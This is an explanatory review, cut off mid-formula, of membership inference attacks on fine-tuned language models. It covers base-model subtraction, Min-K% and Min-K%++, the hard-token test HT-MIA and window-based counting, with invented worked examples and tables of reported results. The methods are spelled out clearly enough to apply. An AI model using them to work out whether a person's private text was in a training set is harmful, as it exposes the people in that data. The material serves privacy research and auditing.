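# How fine-tuning shifts token log-likelihoods for training members and non-members, where in the distribution the gap lies, and when it matters for privacy

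## What is compared: token log-likelihoods of texts seen and not seen in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, usually specialised dataset, such as a hospital's messages or a company's code. The fine-tuned model tends to give higher probability to texts in that dataset, called members, than to comparable texts left out of it, called non-members. This matters for privacy because someone who can read the model's probabilities may be able to use them to tell whether a given text was in the dataset. Researchers call this membership inference.

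Revealing that a text was used in training can cause harm even when the text itself stays hidden. *SoK* (Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who learns in this way that a public figure has a certain disease. It also describes fine-tuning as a more natural target than pretraining, the earlier and much larger phase in which a model learns language in general, because pretraining mostly uses public text, while fine-tuning typically uses a small proprietary set that may hold personal information. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) points out that each item in a small set also has more influence on the model.

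### From probabilities to a log-likelihood change

Most large language models work by next-token prediction. The model takes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The token log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that went to the token which actually comes next:

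log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

A token's log-likelihood is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1 and negative otherwise, so values nearer zero mean better predictions. The token's loss is its log-likelihood with the sign reversed, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-likelihoods. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing evenly among 20 tokens each time.

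Pretraining and fine-tuning both adjust the model's weights to lower this loss. In fine-tuning for question answering or chat, the loss usually counts only the tokens of the response, not the prompt, according to *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025). The same researchers showed fairly directly that fine-tuning affects members and non-members differently. They fine-tuned a Llama model of 3 billion parameters for two epochs (two passes through the data) on HealthCareMagic, a set of medical questions and answers. They then trained it briefly on a mix of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The non-members' loss fell by 0.368 on average and the members' by only 0.125, because the first round of training had already achieved much of the possible reduction in the members' loss.

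To see what a single text contributes, suppose the fine-tuning data contain the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon". The probabilities below are invented. The first word is left out because nothing precedes it.

| Token | Probability, base model | Probability, fine-tuned model | Log-likelihood, base | Log-likelihood, fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ferry | 0.001 | 0.004 | −6.91 | −5.52 | +1.39 |
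| leaves | 0.12 | 0.18 | −2.12 | −1.71 | +0.41 |
| at | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.51 | −0.80 | −0.29 |
| noon | 0.06 | 0.12 | −2.81 | −2.12 | +0.69 |
| Mean | | | −3.09 | −2.54 | +0.55 |

The last column shows the log-likelihood change, which is the fine-tuned model's log-likelihood minus the base model's, so a positive value means fine-tuning made the token more likely. The four changes add up to 2.20, which makes the sentence nine times as probable as before, and perplexity falls from 21.9 to 12.7. One token became less likely even though the sentence is a member, and real texts have many such tokens.

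Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compute this quantity by subtracting log-probabilities as above. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, subtract the fine-tuned model's loss from the base model's loss. Both methods give the same number because loss is the negative log-probability.

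### Why the base model comes into it

Comparing changes in log-likelihood is less simple than comparing the fine-tuned model's values alone, but it accounts for large differences in how predictable texts are. For example, a non-member made of stock phrases might have a mean log-likelihood of −1.30 under the base model and −1.25 after fine-tuning. The latter is far above the ferry sentence's −2.54, so ranking by the fine-tuned values would wrongly identify the non-member as the member. Fine-tuning raises the ferry sentence's value by 0.55 and the non-member's by only 0.05, so ranking by the change correctly identifies the ferry sentence as the member.

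The use of raw loss goes back to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, by Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017). Their loss-threshold test queries the model once and classifies an example as a member if its loss is below a threshold, which can be set using the average training loss. They tried it on regression models, decision trees and image classifiers, but not on language models.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) later showed that differences in difficulty between examples make this test unreliable. On an image classifier, the test was right about 60% of the time overall. It correctly identified all of the 1% of images with the highest loss as non-members, but it was right about only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss. Low loss was weak evidence of membership because many images are easy for any model. Carlini and colleagues also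 trained 1,024 models on random subsets of the data and compared each image's loss with and without training on it. Images differed both in their loss when left out of training and in how much training on them changed it, so no single threshold suits them all.

*JUMP* (2026) notes that a low likelihood is also ambiguous, because either the token is hard to predict or the model has not learned it. The paper studies diffusion language models, which predict a token from the rest of the text and not just from what precedes it.

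A reference model that was not trained on the texts in question can be used to estimate how hard each text is to predict. According to Ilić and colleagues, a text with high likelihood under both models is simply easy, while high likelihood under the fine-tuned model alone suggests memorisation. The obvious reference for a fine-tuned model is its base model, the same network just before fine-tuning. Other references are possible, but Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, warn that the benefit depends heavily on how well the reference approximates the target model and its data.

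Subtraction does not isolate the effect of membership. A non-member that shares the vocabulary and layout of the fine-tuning set also becomes more probable, because the model has learned the genre. Only the members' additional gain, if any, comes from being in the data.

### Two ways to score a membership test

Any number computed from a text, such as its mean log-likelihood change, can serve as a membership score. Suppose ten texts have these scores:

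- Members: 0.61, 0.55, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20
- Non-members: 0.45, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Five members and five non-members make 25 pairs. The two highest-scoring members each score above all five non-members, the next two score above four each, and the last scores above two. The member therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.5 for chance.

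The second measure is the true-positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR). The TPR is the share of members above a threshold, and the FPR is the share of non-members above it. A threshold just over 0.45 flags two of the five members and no non-members, for a TPR of 40% at an FPR of zero. Lowering it to just over 0.30 flags one non-member (an FPR of 20%) and raises the TPR to 80%. Five non-members are too few to measure TPR at 1% FPR. With 1,000 non-members, a 1% FPR would mean wrongly flagging ten.

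The AUC can change little while the TPR at a low FPR drops to zero. If the highest non-member had scored 0.70 instead of 0.45, the AUC would fall only from 0.80 to 0.72, but no threshold could flag any member without also flagging that non-member. Carlini and colleagues argue for reporting the TPR at a low FPR because the AUC averages over all false-positive rates, including rates above 50% that no attacker could use. Neither measure gives precision, the share of flagged texts that are members, which also depends on how common members are among the texts tested.

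The table shows the effect of subtracting the base model's loss by comparing mean loss with and without the subtraction on fully fine-tuned models.

| Study | Fine-tuning data | Model | AUC, loss alone | AUC, base subtracted | TPR at 1% FPR, loss alone | TPR at 1% FPR, base subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and colleagues | WikiText (encyclopedia) | GPT-2 | 0.725 | 0.810 | 4.1% | 5.2% |
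| | AG News (short news) | GPT-2 | 0.742 | 0.773 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| | XSum (news articles) | GPT-2 | 0.742 | 0.961 | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | HealthCareMagic | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.770 | 0.796 | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| | MedInstruct (medical instructions) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.907 | 0.885 | 26.6% | 7.8% |
| | CNN-DM (news summaries) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.929 | 0.925 | 8.8% | 35.4% |

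Subtraction raised the AUC in all nine combinations of dataset and model that Ilić and colleagues tried, but in only five of the nine in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The TPR at low FPR changed even less consistently. On CNN-DM the TPR quadrupled while the AUC barely moved, and on HealthCareMagic the AUC rose while the TPR fell by more than half. Using a reference model is therefore a sensible way to correct for difficulty and often helps a lot, but not always. It probably fails when fine-tuning has already pushed most members' loss well below non-members', because difficulty is then no longer the main obstacle and subtracting the base model's loss mostly adds variation.

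### Quantile gaps, and three levels of comparison

A difference in means does not show where in a distribution the difference lies. For that one can compare quantiles. The 10th percentile of a set of values is the value that a tenth of them fall below. The quantile gap at a fraction q is

G(q) = Q_member(q) − Q_non-member(q)

where Q(q) is the value at that quantile in each group. Say the 10th percentile of log-likelihood changes is −0.50 for members' tokens and −0.60 for non-members'. The gap there is +0.10, meaning that the tokens which fared worst in fine-tuning fared less badly in members. If the 90th percentiles are 1.52 and 1.50, the gap there is only +0.02, and most of the difference sits in the left tail, the low end of the distribution. Averaged over all values of q from 0 to 1, the quantile gap equals the difference in means. It does not pair up tokens, though. The token at the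 members' 10th percentile and the one at the non-members' are usually different words in unrelated texts.

Which tail a token falls in also depends on which quantity is sorted. In the ferry sentence, "ferry" has the lowest log-likelihood of the four tokens and the largest change, so it is in the left tail of the log-likelihoods and the right tail of the log-likelihood changes.

A data point can be a token, a whole text or a collection of texts. A token-level comparison pools all member tokens and compares them with all non-member tokens. Ilić and colleagues used 10,000 members of 128 tokens each in their main experiments, or about 1.28 million member tokens. At the text level, each text contributes one number, such as its mean change in token log-likelihood, so those experiments have 10,000 values a side. At the collection level, one number summarizes many texts that are all members or all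 non-members, such as everything from one publisher.

The gap between members and non-members grows relative to the noise as more tokens are averaged, because averaging reduces noise but not a consistent shift. Suppose that members' tokens gain 0.06 nats more than non-members' on average, and that single tokens vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1.2. The shift is then a twentieth of the standard deviation, and the two token distributions look nearly identical. If tokens were independent, the mean over a text of 400 tokens would have a standard deviation of 1.2/√400 = 0.06, equal to the shift. The mean over 100 such texts would have a standard deviation of 0.006, a tenth of the shift. Real tokens are not independent, and texts differ in ways that averaging over tokens cannot remove, so the actual growth is slower, though it can still be large.

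Puerto and colleagues measured how well pretraining members can be distinguished from non-members as the amount of text increases. They tested Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose training corpus, the Pile, has a published division into training and held-out parts. They combined several likelihood-based scores into one and aggregated it over increasingly long stretches of text. On arXiv papers, the AUC was 0.501 for sentences, 0.528 for paragraphs, 0.697 for whole documents and 0.943 for collections of 500 documents. On Wikipedia, it rose from 0.507 for sentences to 0.844 for collections. The collection figures deserve some caution because there were too few held-out documents to fill separate collections, so the researchers used overlapping ones. On posts from the forum Hacker News, collections reached only 0.709, with very wide variation. Still, AUC rose with the amount of text, as expected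 from the arithmetic, so there can be strong evidence that a collection was in the training data but almost none about any single sentence in it.

### Where the non-members come from

All of these comparisons assume that members and non-members differ only in whether the model trained on them. In their formal definition of the problem, Yeom and colleagues draw the training set and the fresh examples from the same distribution, so guessing membership without using the model does no better than chance. The simplest way to meet this assumption is to split one dataset at random and fine-tune on one part.

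For large pretrained models, many researchers had no such split, so they took texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how this affects the results. With Wikipedia members and non-members from the Pile's own training and test parts, the AUC on the largest Pythia model (12 billion parameters) was 0.516 for loss alone and 0.579 with a reference model subtracted. They then kept the model and the members, all from before March 2020, and replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUCs rose to 0.680 and 0.796, with the larger increase for the score that used a reference model. The newer articles shared fewer phrases with the training data. On average, 13.9% of their seven-word sequences also occurred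 there, against 39.3% for the original non-members. Duan and colleagues conclude that a threshold chosen on such data ends up testing for the date.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows that much of the apparent success of these attacks has nothing to do with the model. On eight published evaluation datasets, simple classifiers that looked only at the texts or captions beat the best reported attacks. The widely used WikiMIA dataset, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its non-members from pages after the start of 2023. Checking whether the latest date mentioned in each text fell before 2023 found 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best published attack, which used a model's probabilities, found 43.2%. A classifier based on word counts found 94.7%.

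Narrowing the time window does not fully remove the differences between the two sets of texts. One dataset compared arXiv papers from February and March 2023. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain the term "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command in the template for a computer vision conference with a deadline that month. Using telltale words to infer membership gave a TPR of 2.7% at 1% FPR, slightly above the 2.5% of the best attack on the model.

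Pretrained models can still leak some information about membership. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models for their attack and did better than chance on pretraining data, though with AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings.

Fine-tuning experiments can avoid the problem because the experimenter has the whole dataset before training starts. Chen and colleagues compared 10,000 texts used in fine-tuning with 10,000 held out from the same source. Lu and colleagues drew their non-members from a held-out fifth of each dataset and ran a word-count classifier as a check. Its AUC was between 0.485 and 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected if the texts alone did not reveal membership.

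## The least likely tokens in a text: Min-K% and the hard-token test

A mean log-likelihood gives every token in a text equal weight. Many tokens, such as the last word of a common phrase, are easy for any model to predict, so they carry little information about whether a model trained on the text. Some membership tests therefore use only the tokens that the model found least likely. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed the best known of these tests, Min-K% Prob (Min-K%), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They hypothesized that an unseen text tends to contain a few words with very low probability, while a text from the training data is less likely to.

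The score is the average log-likelihood of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over the lowest k% of tokens

where E is the number of tokens in that lowest group. A score nearer zero counts as evidence of membership. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on a validation set and settled on 20, which means two tokens in a text of ten. The log-likelihoods below are invented.

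| Text | Log-likelihoods of the ten tokens | Mean | Min-20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6, −2.1, −0.1, −4.0, −1.2, −0.3, −2.9, −0.8, −4.4, −1.6 | −1.80 | −4.20 |
| B | −0.2, −0.9, −8.4, −0.1, −0.5, −1.2, −0.1, −5.6, −0.3, −0.7 | −1.80 | −7.00 |

The two texts have the same mean log-likelihood, so average loss cannot separate them. Min-K% averages the two lowest token log-likelihoods in each text, −4.0 and −4.4 for A and −8.4 and −5.6 for B, so it ranks A as more likely to be a member. But B's two unlikely tokens might be a surname and a house number, and without a reference model Min-K% cannot adjust for how hard they are to predict.

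Shi and colleagues accepted this limitation because they wanted to detect pretraining data. Developers rarely release that data, and training a comparable reference model would cost too much, so the test had to use one model's probabilities alone. This constraint usually doesn't apply to fine-tuned models. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) studies models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Such a model runs only with its base model, so its publisher normally names the base model, and an attacker can download it.

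### Min-K%++

A later version, Min-K%++, was also meant for pretraining data. It adjusts each token's log-likelihood for the alternatives the model was considering at that position:

z_t = (log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) − μ_t) / σ_t

Here μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary at position t, with each token weighted by its own probability. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) and *Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) both give this definition. The final score is the average of the lowest k% of the z values.

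With this adjustment, a token with a low probability can still get a high score. Suppose the actual next token has a probability of 0.1, which Min-K% would treat the same way however the other 0.9 is distributed. If a single rival token has all of it, z is −3.0, because the rival was much more likely. If 18 rivals have 0.05 each, z is +3.0, because the actual token was the most likely of many plausible ones.

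Neither score does very well on pretraining data when members and non-members are similar. Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% and 0.67 for perplexity, but they used WikiMIA, in which the two groups come from different years. Kwak and Kim give results for MIMIR, a benchmark that draws both groups from the Pile and keeps them similar. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on MIMIR's Wikipedia articles, the AUC was 0.535 for loss, 0.542 for Min-K% and 0.579 for Min-K%++.

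### Low-tail scores on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace than pretraining, so the hypothesis has a better chance there. In one experiment close to fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B for one further epoch on 27 million tokens of general text, with 200 examples inserted from each of four question-answering and review datasets. They then tried to distinguish these from 200 held-out examples per dataset. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for perplexity, and was ahead on all four datasets by 0.01 to 0.03. The learning rate mattered far more than the choice between the two methods, as lowering it by a factor of ten reduced the AUC of Min-K% on BoolQ from 0.91 to 0.64.

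Chen and colleagues found a similarly small advantage for Min-K% on a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. On synthetic lessons in the style of Khan Academy, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.595 and loss had 0.568. On synthetic stories the two were nearly equal, at 0.588 and 0.587. Ran and colleagues, using Llama-2 with LoRA, found that Min-K% beat loss by 0.016 to 0.035 on three datasets.

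There is more evidence on Min-K%++, but it is less favourable. In Ilić and colleagues' main experiments, its AUC was 0.012 to 0.060 lower than that of plain loss in all nine combinations of dataset and model. Across twelve further combinations, its AUC was lower in nine, equal in one, and higher by at most 0.006 in two. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) found that it performed worse than loss in five of six comparisons on clinical notes.

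The table shows some of these results. The last column is for a score that uses all tokens but compares the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's. Every study subtracts one loss from the other except that of Jawad and colleagues, who divide them.

| Study | Model | Fine-tuning data | AUC, loss | AUC, Min-K% | AUC, Min-K%++ | AUC, loss compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | Khan Academy style | 0.568 | 0.595 | 0.596 | 0.692 |
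| | Pythia-2.8B | Stories | 0.587 | 0.588 | 0.586 | 0.719 |
| Ran and colleagues | Llama-2, LoRA | AG News | 0.648 | 0.664 | 0.735 | 0.705 |
| | Llama-2, LoRA | MedQA (medical exams) | 0.600 | 0.635 | 0.689 | 0.609 |
| Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2 | WikiText | 0.725 | – | 0.688 | 0.810 |
| | Llama-2, LoRA | AG News | 0.691 | – | 0.639 | 0.844 |
| Jawad and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Asclepius (clinical notes) | 0.633 | – | 0.608 | 0.675 |
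| | Qwen-3-0.6B | Clinicalnotes | 0.810 | – | 0.765 | 0.868 |

Neither Ilić and colleagues nor Jawad and colleagues tested the original Min-K%, so their results are only indirect evidence about Shi's hypothesis. Min-K%++ can fail because of its normalisation even if the lowest raw likelihoods are informative. It is also unclear whether Jawad and colleagues ran the standard Min-K%++, because they describe μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation over the tokens of the text, not over the vocabulary. A score calculated that way would not change if fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of every token in a text by the same amount, so it would miss much of what average loss picks up.

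Results conflict for Llama-2 on AG News. Ran and colleagues found that Min-K%++ had an AUC 0.087 higher than loss, while Ilić and colleagues found it 0.052 lower, although both groups used LoRA for three epochs. Sampling error in Ran and colleagues' results is too small to explain the difference, since their 512 members and 512 non-members give each AUC a standard error of less than 0.02. Ilić and colleagues joined consecutive news items and cut them into pieces of exactly 128 tokens, while Ran and colleagues kept the items separate. The two groups also used different LoRA settings, and neither isolated the cause of the conflict.

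The original hypothesis seems to be right, but the effect is small. In tests on fine-tuned models, Min-K% itself has usually beaten average loss by a few hundredths of AUC or less. Comparing log-likelihoods with the base model's usually helps more, even with a plain average over all tokens. One would expect this if the lowest raw log-likelihoods mostly belong to names, numbers and other tokens that are hard to predict in any text.

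### Counting the hard tokens that became more likely

Jawad and colleagues combine the two ideas in a test called HT-MIA (hard-token membership inference attack). It looks at the least likely tokens, as Min-K% does, but asks how they have changed since the base model. For each text, the test works as follows:

1. It runs the text through the fine-tuned model and the base model and records the probability each gave to every actual next token.
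2. It selects the K tokens with the lowest probabilities under the fine-tuned model. K is a set proportion of the text's length, within a minimum and a maximum.
3. It subtracts the base model's probability from the fine-tuned model's for each of these tokens.
4. It reports the share of the K tokens for which the difference is positive.

The score is therefore the share of hard tokens whose log-likelihood increased. The size of each increase or decrease does not affect the score, so one extreme token cannot dominate it.

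Suppose the base model gave the two hardest tokens in the invented text A log-likelihoods of −3.9 and −4.1, and fine-tuning lowered them to −4.0 and −4.4. For text B, fine-tuning raised them from −9.6 and −6.1 to −8.4 and −5.6. With K = 2, A scores 0 and B scores 1, so HT-MIA ranks B as the likelier member. Min-K% ranks A as likelier, although both tests use the same four tokens.

One reason to expect a signal in hard tokens is that their log-likelihoods have more room to rise. A token that the base model gave a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 nats, while one with a probability of 0.001 can gain up to 6.9.

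To test the method, Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen-3-0.6B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, all small models by current standards. They used two sets of clinical notes, Asclepius and Clinicalnotes, and also fine-tuned the Qwen and LLaMA models on Wikipedia articles and IMDB film reviews. Half of each dataset served as members and the other half as non-members. The strongest of their seven comparison methods was generally the ratio between the fine-tuned and reference models' losses over the full text.

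| Data | Model | AUC, HT-MIA | AUC, ratio | TPR at 10% FPR, HT-MIA | TPR at 10% FPR, ratio | TPR at 1% FPR, HT-MIA | TPR at 1% FPR, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asclepius | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.735 | 0.675 | 37.1% | 23.3% | 8.2% | 2.7% |
| | Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.731 | 0.682 | 31.3% | 22.1% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| | GPT-2 | 0.568 | 0.533 | 11.1% | 11.7% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Clinicalnotes | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.866 | 0.864 | 70.6% | 70.7% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
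| | Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.884 | 0.868 | 68.6% | 64.3% | 38.4% | 28.4% |
| | GPT-2 | 0.698 | 0.644 | 32.2% | 20.8% | 5.2% | 2.0% |

HT-MIA had a higher AUC and a higher TPR at 1% FPR than the ratio in all six cases, though its AUC lead for LLaMA on Clinicalnotes was negligible. On Asclepius with LLaMA, it identified three times as many members at 1% FPR as the ratio, but still missed more than 90% of them. On Wikipedia, its AUC was 0.862 with LLaMA and 0.910 with Qwen, again higher than the ratio's.

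It did worst on Asclepius with GPT-2. At 10% FPR it found 11.1% of members, fewer than any of the seven other methods and hardly more than the 10% expected from random guessing. On IMDB its AUC was clearly lower than the ratio's, at 0.923 against 0.959 for LLaMA and 0.947 against 0.974 for Qwen. Jawad and colleagues suggest that the likelihood of short, formulaic reviews rises fairly evenly across their tokens, which suits a score that uses the whole text. That seems plausible, because a test that drops most tokens and ignores the size of each change loses useful evidence when the gap runs through all of them.

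The test does not require the exact base model. With Qwen-2.5-0.5B as the reference for Qwen-3-0.6B on Clinicalnotes, the AUC fell only from 0.884 to 0.872, although the TPR at 1% FPR fell from 38.4% to 27.7%. Choosing the hard tokens by the base model's probabilities instead of the fine-tuned model's caused a similar drop, to an AUC of 0.865 and a TPR of 29.9%. The fine-tuned model's probabilities may work better because tokens that fine-tuning made less likely tend to end up among that model's least likely tokens, and non-members have more of them.

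### How much of the signal is in the hard tokens

Jawad and colleagues illustrate the token-level pattern with one member and one non-member from Clinicalnotes, scored with Qwen. Many tokens became more likely in both texts, but the largest increases in probability were above 0.2 for the member and barely above 0.1 for the non-member.

The contrast was sharper among the hardest tokens, where about 91% rose in likelihood in the member and 70% in the non-member. We can't tell from a single pair of texts how typical this is. On the same model and dataset, Jawad and colleagues also tried cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9 for calling a text a member, and 0.6 worked best. That cutoff would wrongly flag a non-member with a score of 70%.

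The paper's appendix offers a mathematical argument for the method. If the gap between members and non-members never shrinks as tokens get harder, then the K hardest tokens contain the largest total gap. That follows easily, but the premise is the very thing in question. The appendix also shows that errors become rare quickly as K grows. If each hard token rises independently with probability p in members, the chance that a member scores at or below a cutoff τ, with τ less than p, is at most

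exp(−2K(p − τ)²)

If the likelihood of each hard token rose independently with probability 0.91 in every member and 0.70 in every non-member, about 55 hard tokens per text would be enough to find 95% of members at 1% FPR, but the measured figure for Qwen on Clinicalnotes was 38.4%. Token likelihoods in the same text probably rise and fall together to some extent, and fine-tuning surely affects some texts more than others.

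HT-MIA also differs from the full-text ratio in two ways, since it uses fewer tokens and counts rises instead of comparing total losses. Jawad and colleagues did not report a count over all tokens, so their results do not show how much of the improvement comes from choosing hard ones.

Ran and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they use averages throughout. They took the difference between Min-K% under the fine-tuned model and under the base model, which raised its AUC from 0.664 to 0.731 on AG News, from 0.550 to 0.595 on a set of chatbot conversations and from 0.635 to 0.674 on MedQA. Doing the same with the loss over all tokens gave 0.705, 0.583 and 0.609. The hard tokens therefore gave a higher AUC than the full text on all three datasets, although only the MedQA difference is large for a test with 512 texts on each side.

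Counting the tokens whose log-likelihood rose also seems to help. Ilić and colleagues compared ways of combining the log-likelihood changes of tokens that a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL had predicted wrongly. The share of these tokens that rose gave an AUC of 0.904, compared with 0.877 for the mean change. Their own Error Zone score, which divides the total rise by the total fall among these tokens, had an AUC of 0.895, but this dropped to 0.855 when they kept only the harder tokens outside the model's ten most likely predictions.

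## All tokens: the window-based study finds the gap in the left tail

Min-K% and HT-MIA both start with a few chosen tokens, so they cannot show where in a whole text the gap lies. Chen and colleagues looked at the log-likelihood changes of all tokens and found the gap was clearest in the left tail, among tokens that fine-tuning had made less likely. Ilić and colleagues, who looked only at tokens the model had predicted wrongly, found it was clearest in the right tail.

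The experiment used Pythia-2.8B and the Khan Academy part of Cosmopedia, a large collection of synthetic text. The language model Mixtral wrote the lessons in this part from course outlines on the Khan Academy website. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia for three epochs on 10,000 lessons and held out another 10,000 as non-members. They cut every text to 512 tokens, just over 10 million in all, and calculated the change in log-likelihood at each token.

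### Similar gains, smaller losses

Fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of members' tokens by 0.393 nats on average and that of non-members' tokens by 0.331. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the genre, and members' tokens gained only 0.062 nats more than non-members'. The gap is even smaller, at 0.036 nats, when calculated from the perplexities in the same paper (gains of 0.313 and 0.277), perhaps because the averaging differs.

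The log-likelihoods of most tokens hardly changed, but a few changed a great deal. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and rises with the weight of extreme values, was above 18 in both groups. Skewness, which is positive when the right tail is longer, was 2.82 for members and 2.63 for non-members. About 1.77% of members' tokens lay more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% in a normal distribution.

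The right tails of the two distributions nearly coincide, meaning very large gains in likelihood were about as common in non-members as in members. The largest gain in a text is therefore weak evidence of membership. In the left tail, the members' curve lies slightly but consistently further to the right, meaning fewer of their tokens became much less likely. A token that fine-tuning made less likely can therefore still be evidence of membership, if its likelihood would have fallen further in a text outside the training data.

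Chen and colleagues inferred this from a log-scale plot of the two densities and gave no figure for the gap in either tail. On such a plot, a uniform shift can look larger in one tail than in the other. Suppose the density shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.3 nats towards the left and every 1.5 nats towards the right. Shifting the whole distribution right by 0.06 nats would lower the density in the left tail by 18% and raise it in the right tail by only 4%, although the quantile gap would be 0.06 nats everywhere. The plot alone therefore cannot establish that the quantile gap is largest in the left tail.

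### Why members might lose less

The proposed explanation has two parts. The first concerns domain-specific tokens, which are words and phrases that recur throughout the fine-tuning data. Because they are so frequent, fine-tuning greatly raises their likelihood in any text of the genre, for members and non-members alike.

The other part concerns the tokens whose probability falls. Probabilities at each position add up to 1, so when the model raises some, it must lower others. Training also raised the probability of the words that occur in member texts, which limits their losses, but it did not do this for non-member texts.

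For example, suppose a base model gives "lesson" a probability of 0.05 after the words "In this", and "photograph" a probability of 0.02. Fine-tuning on lessons might raise "lesson" to 0.50, a gain of 2.30 nats that is the same for members and non-members. In a non-member that continues with "photograph", the probability of that word might fall to 0.005, a change of −1.39 nats. In a member, it might fall only to 0.008, a change of −0.92 nats. The difference of 0.47 nats would then come entirely from tokens that became less likely.

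This explanation is plausible because the training signal that raises the correct token's probability, p, is proportional to 1 − p, so it is strongest when the model gives that token a low probability. But Chen and colleagues offer the explanation as a belief. They did not test either part of it on Pythia or report which words made up the tails. Testing the protective effect would require training the model with and without the same text and comparing the changes token by token, much as Carlini and colleagues did with images.

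### How large gains obscure the average

Chen and colleagues then built a simple model of the change Δ_j at token j:

Δ_j = m · δ_j + ξ_j + ε_j

Here m is 1 for members and 0 for non-members. The membership effect δ_j is positive at some tokens and zero at the rest. ξ_j is the gain on domain-specific tokens. This gain is large but occurs at only about 2% of positions, a figure based on the share of extreme values. ε_j is ordinary fluctuation.

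The average change over a text mixes all three. Suppose each domain-specific token gains 5 nats. Ten such tokens in a 512-token text raise its average by 0.098 nats, and fifteen raise it by 0.146. A non-member with five more such tokens than a member would therefore gain an extra 0.049 nats, offsetting most of the 0.062-nat gap between the groups.

The data do not support the paper's suggestion that the noise may have infinite variance, which would let one outlier dominate a whole text's average. In a sample of millions of tokens, infinite variance would normally produce a kurtosis far above 18. Large gains make the average noisy, but it still separates members from non-members to some extent, with an AUC of 0.692 on these lessons.

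The model also does not explain the main finding. It has no term for tokens that fine-tuning makes less likely, and it does not predict that the membership effect would appear in the left tail in particular.

### Counting windows instead of averaging changes

The attack that Chen and colleagues propose, WBC (window-based comparison), limits the influence of large gains by ignoring their size. It slides a window of w consecutive tokens along the text, adds up the changes inside it, and records only whether the sum is positive:

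T(w) = (1/(n − w + 1)) · Σ 1[Δ_i + … + Δ_{i+w−1} > 0]

The sum runs over all n − w + 1 windows in a text of n tokens, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. T(w) is therefore the share of windows that became more likely. WBC averages this share over ten window lengths from 2 to 40 tokens, with more of them at the short end.

The invented texts below have eight tokens each.

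| Text | Log-likelihood changes | Mean change | Tokens above zero | Three-token windows above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | +0.2, −0.1, +0.3, +0.1, −0.3, +0.4, +0.1, −0.2 | +0.06 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Non-member | −0.2, +4.0, −0.3, −0.1, +0.1, −0.4, −0.1, +0.2 | +0.40 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 6 |

The non-member has the higher mean because of a single gain of 4.0. That gain affects only two of the six windows, so the member has the higher share of positive windows. In a 512-token text, one outlier can affect at most three of the 510 three-token windows.

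Discarding the size of a change also discards information, so counting signs is not always better than averaging. The comparison depends on the asymptotic relative efficiency, which is the ratio of the sample sizes that two tests need to do equally well in large samples:

ARE(sign, mean) = 4 · f(0)² · Var

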